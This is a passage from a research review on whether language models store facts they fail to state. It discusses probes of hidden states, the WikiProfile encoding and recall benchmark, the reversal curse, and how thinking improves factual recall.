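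The experiment tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on questions about which actor played a character in a film. Lu sampled eight answers per question, kept one right and one wrong answer where both occurred, and asked the model whether each was correct. Lu then kept only the pairs where both verdicts were confident, with a "yes" probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The hidden states came from the last token of the answer, which preceded the request for a verdict.

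With $\mu_A$ for the average hidden state in cell A, and so on, Lu computed one direction for opinion and one for correctness:

$$W_{\text{opinion}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\right], \qquad W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right]$$

The first direction compares accepted with rejected answers, giving right and wrong answers equal weight. The second compares right with wrong answers, giving accepted and rejected answers equal weight. An ordinary comparison of right answers that were accepted (A) with wrong answers that were rejected (D) yields the sum of the two directions, so it mixes correctness with acceptance.

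Lu then tested both directions on new questions from the same subject, using only cells B and C. The opinion column shows how well the first direction separated accepted from rejected answers, and the correctness column shows how well the second separated right from wrong answers.

| Model | Subject | Opinion (AUC) | Correctness (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | maths | 0.649 | 0.476 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | films | 0.723 | 0.483 |
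| Llama 3.1 8B | maths | 0.652 | 0.693 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | films | 0.915 | 0.219 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | maths | 0.743 | 0.395 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | films | 0.758 | 0.352 |
| OLMo 3 7B | maths | 0.899 | 0.422 |
| OLMo 3 7B | films | 0.867 | 0.315 |

The correctness direction did better than chance only for Llama on mathematics. For Llama on films, its AUC was 0.219, so it ranked the wrong but accepted answer above the right but rejected one about 78% of the time.

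Lu also fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on the other. All eight opinion directions stayed above chance, with AUCs from 0.572 to 0.928, but all eight correctness directions reversed, with AUCs from 0.167 to 0.441. A direction computed without verdicts, by subtracting the average wrong answer from the average right one, also reversed. In every transfer test it favoured wrong answers that the model accepted.

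These results do not show that the hidden states lack information about correctness. Lu also analysed all four cells together and compared answers to the same question. With $o = 1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, and $s = 1$ for an accepted answer and $-1$ for a rejected one, the score along a transferred direction is roughly

$$\text{score} = \beta_{\text{OC}}\, o + \beta_{\text{SJ}}\, s + \text{other terms}$$

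For Llama's correctness direction, fitted on mathematics and tested on films, $\beta_{\text{OC}}$ was 0.211 and $\beta_{\text{SJ}}$ was 0.554. Being right raised an answer's score, but being accepted raised it more. The average difference between a right but rejected answer and a wrong but accepted one is then

$$2(\beta_{\text{OC}} - \beta_{\text{SJ}}) = 2(0.211 - 0.554) \approx -0.69$$

in standard deviations of the score. The correctness coefficient was positive in all eight transfer tests, and in each the opinion coefficient was larger.

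Two features of the design may make the result worse for probes than it would be in general. Cells B and C contain only answers that the model confidently misjudges, so any score that follows the model's verdict must fail there. Lu also used differences between averages, whereas a probe fitted by logistic regression could give less weight to opinion if its training data included enough misjudged answers.

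The Inside-Out probe's training data probably included few such answers. The model would presumably accept most of the greedy answers in the training pairs and reject many of the wrong samples, so these pairs resemble Lu's comparison of A with D.

The comparison with P(True) is the best reply. A probe that only reproduced the verdict would have the same $K$ as P(True), but the probe did better for every model and relation. If $u$ is the share of pairs that only the probe orders correctly, and $v$ the share that only P(True) orders correctly, then

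$$K(\text{probe}) - K(\text{P(True)}) = u - v$$

In the Volvo question, $u$ is 3/8 and $v$ is 0. A positive difference means the probe corrects more of P(True)'s mistakes than it adds. It could do this by reading the fact, or by reading a cleaner version of the model's opinion than the model gives when asked to choose between "A" and "B". Reporting $u$ for the pairs that P(True) most confidently gets wrong would be a harder test of the probe, and closely comparable to Lu's.

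### Recall that leads to a wrong answer

A model can produce an error from something it learned. The name Barack Obama often occurs near "Chicago", and a model may use this association to state that he was born there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call this an associated hallucination. An unassociated one has little to do with the subject, as when a model knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston and names Portland as her birthplace. (To illustrate a correct answer from the same association, they use the statement that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught there but studied elsewhere.)

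One study gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual sentences to complete. It sorted the errors by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

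The researchers then trained classifiers to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUCs.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
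| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Unassociated errors can be detected well from the hidden states, but also from the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, which require no access to the model. Associated errors are much harder to detect, and they are more common for well-known subjects. Among roughly the most popular third of Llama's subjects, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For the least popular subjects, the figures were 1% and 94%.

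Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and much less whether the result is true. Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the researchers selected only errors that depended strongly on the subject, which they acknowledge for attention. As separate evidence, they corrupted the hidden states of the subject and of the last token, and both changes affected associated errors much as they affected correct answers.

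An experiment with further training supports their conclusion. They trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering those it got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had previously answered correctly.

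These probes read the hidden state before the answer, so unlike the Inside-Out probe, they do not compare candidate answers. But recall could still affect $K$, because many of the wrong answers in the probe's training data were probably improvised, and the probe might have learned to separate recalled answers from improvised ones.

"BMW" is a good test because B58 is the name of a BMW engine. A probe that detected only strong association should have scored "BMW" high, but this one ranked it near the bottom, so it detected more than association in this case. A single question doesn't show how often that happens. Most questions have well over a hundred wrong candidates, and probably only a few of them are strongly associated with the subject. A probe that detected only association could therefore order most pairs correctly and still rank a strongly associated wrong answer first. This would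 fit the finding that Gemma's probe greatly improved $K$ but added only one percentage point of accuracy when it selected answers. Calculating $K$ separately for strongly associated wrong answers would show whether association explains that gap.

### Other subjects and other wordings

If a probe reads truth, it should also work on statements about subjects it wasn't trained on. Orgad and colleagues found only limited transfer between tasks, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report a similar failure with much simpler material in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Common linear probes did moderately well on the subject they were trained on and worse on the other two.

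The datasets also contain statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model cannot have learned whether this is true. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified such sentences as true or false, even though they could withhold a label. Probes trained to recognise such statements as a third class did better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the direction for "true" was not simply the opposite of the direction for "false".

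A low score from a two-way probe can mean either that the model has information against an answer or that it has no relevant information. The difference matters less when the probe is used only to rank answers, because a supported answer should rank above both kinds of low-scoring answer. It matters when the model has no support for any candidate, because the probe still ranks one of them highest.

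Another test is to reword the same facts. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem, and its subtitle attributes representations of truthfulness to "superficial resemblance". Lu cites it for the finding that true and false statements can become harder to separate when the test material differs from the training material. This objection applies to Inside-Out because it uses only one wording of each question. If the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first for one wording and "BMW" first for another, its $K^*$ over both wordings would be 0.

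### Plausible answers

Ranking answers within a question controls for the question's difficulty, and beating P(True) shows that the probe does more than repeat the model's stated verdict. Neither rules out the possibility that correct answers are more plausible regardless of the question.

Villuri and colleagues measured this effect in their logic task. A probe had an AUC of 0.962 with the premises and the proposed conclusion, 0.817 without any premises, and 0.828 with the premises of another problem. Most of its margin over chance was therefore available from the conclusion alone. For conclusions made false by adding a negation, the conclusion alone gave an AUC of 0.933. For those made false by swapping the roles of two names, so that the true and false versions used the same words, it gave only 0.592, but the probe with the premises reached 0.915. The probe did use the premises, but how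 much they helped depended on how the conclusion was made false, which the average AUC doesn't show.

The same problem could occur with the spouse questions. A gold answer from Wikidata names a real person, often one with some public record. Some of the wrong names a model produces over 1,000 samples are probably invented or belong to people who rarely appear in its training data. A probe that detected familiar names might rank the gold answer high without any information about the marriage.

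The training data could teach the probe to detect whether a name belongs to a real person, because the correct examples were real spouses and the wrong ones probably included more invented names. Classifiers that received only words could not tell whether a new combination of first name and surname belongs to a real person, but the language model's hidden states might well contain that information.

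The manufacturer example is partial evidence that the probe reads more than familiarity. "BMW", "Stellantis" and "BMW Group" are all real and familiar, yet the probe ranked them below "Volvo Buses". The probe also beat the external scores on all four relations, so familiarity would have to help it on each one to explain this. P(True) can benefit from familiarity too, though perhaps less than a probe trained on labelled examples.

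A version of Villuri and colleagues' control would measure the effect directly. One would keep the candidates for the Volvo question but place them after a question about another product, such as a camera, and compute $K$ with the original labels. If the probe still put "Volvo Buses" first, it would be responding to the answer itself. The evidence that it has read the fact is the amount by which $K$ falls when the question is replaced:

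$$K(\text{own question}) - K(\text{other question})$$

The same calculation for P(True) would show whether the probe's lead depends on the question or comes from scoring certain names higher whatever the question. This control tests for the effect of plausibility better than more sampling or a larger test set would, because it changes only the information that should determine the answer.

### Why a decodable fact may go unused

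Even if the probe passes this test and does read who makes the B58, the model may not use that information when it answers. A probe can read any direction in the hidden state, but the rest of the model responds much more to some directions than to others.

The last step of the computation shows this most simply. Leaving aside a final rescaling, a matrix $U$ converts the last hidden state $h$ into token scores, $z = Uh$. Moving $h$ by an amount $c$ along the probe's direction $\theta$ gives

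$$z' = U(h + c\,\theta) = z + c\,U\theta$$

If $U\theta$ is zero, moving the activation along $\theta$ does not change the scores, however accurately the probe reads the fact. Similarly, if the probe reads an earlier layer, the later layers might not use $\theta$. The information could be a by-product of processing the words, or the model could use it for something other than choosing the answer.

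To find out, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see what happens to the output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this with unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is in". They pushed the hidden state of the last token along a probe's direction, once forwards and once backwards, and measured how the log-probabilities of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length changed. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two effects:

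$$\beta_3 = (\Delta^{+}_{\text{correct}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{correct}}) - (\Delta^{+}_{\text{random}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{random}})$$

If the forward push raises "Latvia" by 0.5 and the backward push lowers it by 0.4, while the same pushes raise the random ending by 0.2 and lower it by 0.1, then $\beta_3$ is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. Subtracting the random ending's change removes any effect the push has on all text alike.

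Across the 16 models and three datasets, this effect averaged 0.439 standard deviations for the researchers' own probe and 0.155 for a simple difference between the averages of true and false statements. A probe from the earlier study *Truth is Universal* had an effect of 0.411 even though it transferred poorly between subjects, so a direction can evidently influence the output without being a general signal of truth.

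The comparison with random text does not rule out plausibility as the explanation here either. A push that made the model more likely to name any country would favour both "Latvia" and "Estonia" over random tokens. A false ending of the same kind would be a stricter control. The reported effect sizes also ignore the sign of $\beta_3$, so they measure whether the push affected the correct ending differently than random text, but do not by themselves show whether it made that ending more likely.

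For Inside-Out, the most direct intervention would be on the model's verdict about a proposed answer, since the probe reads the hidden state after that answer. One could show Gemma the question with "Volvo Buses" and remove the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{\theta^{\top} h}{\theta^{\top}\theta}\,\theta$$

If P(True) separated right from wrong answers less well after the probe's direction was removed, and removing random directions of the same size had no such effect, the model probably used this information to judge answers. If nothing changed, the model might not use the fact, even though a probe can decode it, or it might hold a second copy in another direction. Explaining why Gemma outputs "BMW" would require intervening before the answer begins, when the hidden state contains no proposed answer for this probe to judge.

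## Do the largest models also fail to state facts they have stored?

Probes and interventions need access to a model's hidden states, which OpenAI and Google don't give customers for GPT-5 or Gemini 3. Customers can't see the token probabilities of most closed models either. The companies also keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check whether it includes a particular fact.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, infer what a model has stored from its answers alone. They reason that a model is most likely to reproduce a stored fact when given the text that originally came before it. If the model completes that text correctly but fails when asked about the fact out of context, they conclude that it has stored the fact in its parameters but failed to recall it.

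### One fact and ten tests

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each fact connects a subject with an object that comes later in the text. In one example, the subject is the band Oasis and the object is the Boardwalk, the Manchester club where the band played its first gig.

Two tests measure whether a model has encoded this fact. In the first, the model receives the Wikipedia text up to the name of the club and has to continue it. In the second, a question about the club replaces the unfinished sentence. Across the benchmark, the text before the answer averages 116 words and never contains the answer.

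Four questions, asked without the text, test whether the model knows the fact. Two direct questions ask where Oasis played its first show, one in words close to Wikipedia's and the other in a more conversational style. Two reverse questions ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, also in two wordings. The last four tests are multiple-choice versions of these questions, with four options each.

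Calderon and colleagues gave all ten tests to 13 models, with and without thinking, which here means any text that a model generates before its final answer. GPT-5 and the Gemini models have special training for this, while GPT-4.1 and the open Gemma 3 models did it because the prompt told them to. Each model responded eight times to each test, which produced about 4.5 million responses in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them as correct, incorrect, partially correct or other. If $c_q$ responses to a question are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade is

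$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

With three correct responses, one incorrect response and four in the remaining categories, the grade is 0.75. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. To encode a fact $f$, it has to pass at least one of the two encoding tests ($\mathcal{E}_f$) without thinking. To know the fact, it has to pass all four questions ($Q_f$):

$$\text{encodes } f: \; \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f: \; \forall q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

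The combinations give five profiles, shown here for the Boardwalk fact.

| Profile | Names the club when given the text | Answers all four questions without thinking | Answers all four with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

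For fewer than 0.5% of facts, a model failed both encoding tests but still answered all four questions without thinking. Calderon and colleagues attribute these cases to sampling noise or grading errors.

### What the models encode and recall

The table gives percentages of all facts for eight of the 13 models. "Encoded" is the sum of the three columns after it, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
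|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

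Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly every fact, but without thinking it failed to recall 25.8% of all facts despite having encoded them. For GPT-5, the figure was 33.7%. Thinking recovered more than half of these facts for both models, and about 40% to 65% of such facts across the models trained to think. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that those models had not encoded.

Some of this recovery could come from asking again. A model that narrowly fails a question might pass it on a second set of eight responses, even without thinking. This would raise recovery more for encoded facts, since a model is probably closer to passing the questions about them. Calderon and colleagues point out that thinking also makes models fail on some facts they know without it, so the total number of facts known with or without thinking slightly overstates the number known with thinking.

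The encoding rates of 95% to 98% apply to easier facts than most. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, and a fact in the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page has probably been repeated elsewhere. Models may well have encoded far fewer of the spouses and record labels that Gekhman and colleagues asked about.

As the Gemma models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they failed to encode fell from 85% to 23%, while the share they encoded but didn't directly recall rose from about 13% to 40%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve its recall. However, the larger Gemma models encoded far more facts and also directly recalled a larger share of them: 6%, 24%, 37% and 47% across the four sizes, from smallest to largest.

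### One success out of two, four out of four

A model needs only one success to encode a fact but four to know it. Suppose it passes every test with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the Wikipedia text gives it no advantage at all. Then

$$P(\text{encodes}) = 1 - (1-p)^2, \qquad P(\text{knows}) = p^4$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the model encodes 99% of facts and knows 66%. The definitions alone produce a gap of 33 percentage points, almost exactly the gap Calderon and colleagues measured for GPT-5.

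In practice, the results for four questions about the same fact are not independent. If a model always passed either all four or none, it would know 90% of facts in this example. The published results suggest that GPT-5 is much closer to independence than to this extreme. Without thinking, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. It would have passed all four for 61% if success in the two directions were independent, and for 74% if the overlap were as large as possible. The actual share was about 65%.

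By these figures, GPT-5 passed both wordings in at least one direction for about 92% of encoded facts, so it failed in both directions for only about 8%. A model that says where Oasis first played but can't name the band that first played at the Boardwalk has a recall failure by this definition, although it states the fact when asked in the other direction.

The direct questions match the encoding tests more closely, because both have the same answer. On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its encoded facts, or about 16% of all facts. This is roughly half the headline figure of 33.7%.

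Calderon and colleagues defend the stricter rule by arguing that knowledge should hold up when a question is reworded or reversed. Someone who asks the reverse question still gets a wrong answer, even if the model would have answered the direct one correctly. The headline figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many encoded facts GPT-5 cannot state reliably in every form, but it greatly overstates how many it cannot state at all.

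Calderon and colleagues checked the robustness of their results in several ways. When they raised the threshold from 0.5 to as high as 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures remained common. Three ways of handling partially correct answers gave similar profiles. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. When the researchers resampled the eight responses, pass rates on single tests varied by no more than about half a percentage point in either direction.

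The pass rates for the two wordings did not differ significantly in any of 104 comparisons. But equal pass rates don't show that a model passes both wordings for the same facts. If it passed each wording for 90% of facts but failed them on entirely different facts, it would pass both for only 80%.

Faulty questions also affect knowing more than encoding, because a single bad question is enough to make a fact count as unknown. The researchers reviewed 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as low quality. In another sample of 50 facts where three of the four models had answered wrongly, they found three errors. Bad questions therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap. The rule that encoding requires one success while knowing requires four has a much larger effect, and these checks don't change it.

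### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues conclude that large models have stored most rare facts but have difficulty accessing them. Researchers have often attributed poor performance on rare facts to a lack of capacity to store them. The study compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of its Wikipedia pages, using page views as a rough guide to how often each fact appears in training data. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The gap was also larger for recall than for encoding in nine of the other models, but not in the three smallest Gemma models.

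The two rules exaggerate this contrast. If the four results were independent, recall of 84.6% and 63.3% would mean passing 95.9% and 89.2% of individual questions. With the same pass rates on the encoding tests, the model would encode 99.8% and 98.8% of the facts. A difference of 7 points per question would therefore become 21 points for recall but only 1 for encoding. This is only an illustration, since the results are not independent and the observed encoding gap was 5 points. Comparing pass rates on individual tests, with and without the Wikipedia text, would be fairer.

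Thinking increased Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3, which reduced the gap between the two from about 21 points to 12.5.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the difficulty that models have with reverse questions. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." When prompted with the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than random words. For other celebrities, the training statements put the description first, and the models failed when prompted with the name.

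In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, which says that a few things appear very often in text and most appear rarely. A rare fact may therefore occur in only one order.

All of the 13 models in WikiProfile except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. In the multiple-choice versions, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models hold the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. Their results were similar when they included facts that a model had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people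 or places.

But a model can pass the multiple-choice test without having stored the association in both directions. When "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can use the direct association and recall the club from the band. It can do the same for the other bands and choose the one that matches. Without options, it has to start from the Boardwalk and recall Oasis, so success with options doesn't show that it has stored the association in that direction. Some options may also be easy to reject. One published question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong options is "Friends Again".

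The encoding tests can count a fact as encoded even if the model learned it in only one direction, because the answer is always the object, here the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues did not write reverse versions because the Wikipedia text often contains the subject, frequently as the page title.

Two controlled studies make this more plausible. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that reduce the reversal curse. The methods worked only when training explicitly required the model to predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. They found little sign of a single representation for both directions, and their probes were consistent with a separate entry for each. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the reversal curse to the order of the training text, since the models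 it tested did understand inverse relations. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

For GPT-5, thinking cut the difference between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. The model could have retrieved reverse associations that it had failed to access without thinking. But it could also have listed candidates, such as bands from Manchester, and recalled where each one first played, which requires only direct associations. WikiProfile may therefore count some missing reverse associations as recall failures.

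### Can a model infer the answer from the text?

A model might complete the Wikipedia text without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues describe how it could infer the Boardwalk from knowing that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club in the 1990s, and that new bands played there. To limit such reasoning, they do not allow thinking in the encoding tests. A large model may still be able to guess this way without writing out the steps, especially if the text mentions Manchester.

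They also tried to select answers that are hard to guess. Their instructions give "South Africa" as a bad choice for completing a sentence that says the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg, because a reader could supply the country without knowing anything about Airlink. Three further checks eliminated nearly two thirds of about 34,000 candidate answers. But the same instructions give "tennis player" as an excellent choice after the words "is a British professional" in a text about Liam Broady, although a model that had never encountered Broady would have a fair chance of guessing it.

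Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so a weak model evidently can't infer most of the answers from the text. Stronger models have more background knowledge and can guess better, so some of the increase from 14% to 98% could come from guessing. Every correct guess about a fact that a model can't recall adds to its apparent recall failures.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues gave 16 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors on answers longer than one token. But the first token also provides information. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing the fact.

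Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer and gave the model each question twice, once with the first token of its correct answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. They matched the pairs so that the model had assigned the two tokens similar probabilities. If the correct token helped only by supplying information, the model should have continued both with similar confidence. In the four models they tested this way, the continuation was more confident after the correct token for 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. They conclude that models often recognise a correct start that they did not produce. But 33% to 40% of questions did not show this preference, so some of the corrected answers may still be guesses.

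A comparable control for WikiProfile would keep the text but replace Oasis with an invented band from Manchester. If the model still wrote "the Boardwalk", it would probably be guessing from the setting. Researchers could also run the encoding tests on events too recent to be in a model's training data, and use its success rate to estimate how often it guesses correctly.

### How this differs from the gap that probes measure

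For the same question, Gekhman and colleagues compare a score from hidden states with scores from output probabilities. Calderon and colleagues instead compare a model's written answers with and without the text that originally preceded the fact, so their method provides no evidence about what a probe could decode from GPT-5.

The two methods can also classify the same fact differently. Gemma 2 9B never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked that answer first. Under WikiProfile's definition, the fact would count as encoded only if the model wrote the name after reading the relevant text. That seems possible, because the text would presumably make clear that the B58 is a bus. A model could also write "the Boardwalk" when given the text, even if no probe could detect the right answer in its hidden states for the question alone.

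Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts that the right context would bring out. Researchers could test this directly on the Gemma 3 models, which they can both probe and evaluate with WikiProfile. If a probe ranked the correct answer first for most encoded facts that the model failed to recall, the two methods would largely measure the same thing. Until someone runs this test, it makes little sense to compare the 40% gap in $K$ with GPT-5's 33.7%, which is a share of facts.

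### Newer models

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since this study. *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary that two of the researchers, Calderon and Yona, published in August 2026, still covers the same 13 models. Newer models won't necessarily have better recall. GPT-5.2 came after GPT-5 but encoded fewer facts and directly recalled fewer of them. Repeating the test would be inexpensive, since a full WikiProfile run on a frontier model costs about $500.

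The closest evidence on a newer model comes from *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 and models from the Gemini 3 family. It asked them for stock index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, and also asked them to accept or reject proposed answers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time, an average of 84%.

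The comparison needs a correction because random guessing would get half of the yes-no decisions right. If GPT-5.4 recognised a share $k$ of the scores and guessed on the rest, then

$$0.84 = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad k = 0.68$$

The gap between recognising and producing a score is then 18 points instead of 34. It may be smaller still, because a model that has stored only who won can reject some wrong scores.

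Such recognition can be imprecise. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a particular song had held a particular music chart position in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. They apparently associated the song with the position, but less reliably with the date. So GPT-5.4 also recognises more than it produces, but this doesn't show how many complete facts it has stored and cannot recall.

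Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not meaningfully help the models produce these facts, whereas thinking helped models recover many facts in WikiProfile. The subject matter may explain part of the difference. A model trying to recall where Oasis first played can write down facts about the band and the Manchester clubs of the time, but little it could write would lead it to a lottery number.

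## What helps a model recall a fact it has stored?

In WikiProfile, thinking recovered about 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that models otherwise failed to recall. The reason is not obvious. Writing out intermediate steps helps a model with a mathematics problem because each step gives it something to build on, but a question like "Who is the author of this book?" has no such steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps with these questions in *Thinking to Recall*.

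The experiments used three models whose thinking can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so any difference in accuracy comes from how it uses what it has stored. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of difficult factual questions, and half from the four EntityQuestions relations used in the Inside-Out study.

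About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions ask for a single fact. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped more with the other, more complex questions, as it should have if it mainly worked by breaking questions into parts. However, there were few complex questions, and the estimates for them were imprecise.

### More right answers in a hundred samples

Thinking could make a model choose the right answer more often among those it already produces, or it could bring up answers that it otherwise never gives. To tell these apart, the study drew 100 samples per question in each mode and computed pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimate is

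$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 2 correct answers in 100 samples, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%.

If thinking raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 50% per sample, pass@1 rises by 40 points, but pass@100 hardly changes because 100 samples would almost certainly include a right answer even without thinking. If thinking instead raises the chance from 0.01% to 5%, pass@1 rises by only 5 points, but pass@100 rises from 1% to 99%. A gain from thinking that persists at large $k$ therefore suggests that thinking lets the model produce answers it would otherwise almost never give.

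For all three models and both datasets, the pass@k curve was higher with thinking, and the gap was often larger at high $k$ than at $k = 1$. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k. Gekhman and colleagues summarise each pair of curves as a weighted average of the relative gains:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k \cdot \dfrac{\text{pass@}k_{\text{on}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}{\text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

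Three quarters of the weight in $\Omega$ falls on values of $k$ above 50, so $\Omega$ is a poor measure of the accuracy of a single answer. It was higher for the less accurate models, and the researchers take this as a sign that those models have more hidden knowledge. However, $\Omega$ is relative, like the gap in $K$, so the same gain in points produces a larger $\Omega$ in a model that starts lower.

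The sampling settings may also exaggerate how many answers were out of reach. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a top-p of 0.95 in both modes, so it sampled only from the most probable tokens that together reach 95% probability. If the right answer begins with a token at 3% and more probable tokens already add up to 96%, that answer can never appear. Without the cut-off, it would have about a 95% chance of appearing in 100 samples. Thinking changes the text before the answer, which may sometimes bring the token within the cut-off.

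The comparison for Qwen is less even, because its top-p was 0.95 with thinking and 0.8 without. The stricter cut-off probably excluded some right answers when the model wasn't thinking, so part of the near doubling may come from the settings. Those settings follow the developer's recommendations, but a fair test of which answers the model can reach would remove the cut-off in both modes.

More varied guesses can also raise pass@k. For example, if thinking makes a model try several recent years for Mary Engle Pennington's entry into the National Inventors Hall of Fame, instead of repeating one, it will eventually guess the right year. But variety alone doesn't raise the accuracy of a single answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved on that measure.

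### Repeating a meaningless phrase

Gekhman and colleagues proposed two explanations for the gains and tested both on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that the additional text lets the model do more computation, regardless of the text's content. To test this, they replaced each piece of thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again.

| | Thinking off | Repeated phrase | Thinking on |
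|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

The last column leaves out 25 of the 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions and 39 of the 1,000 EntityQuestions, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others. Even if the model had always answered the missing questions correctly, the repeated phrase would account for at least 60% of the gain in accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified and 75% on EntityQuestions. At larger $k$, real thinking had a clearer advantage over the repeated phrase.

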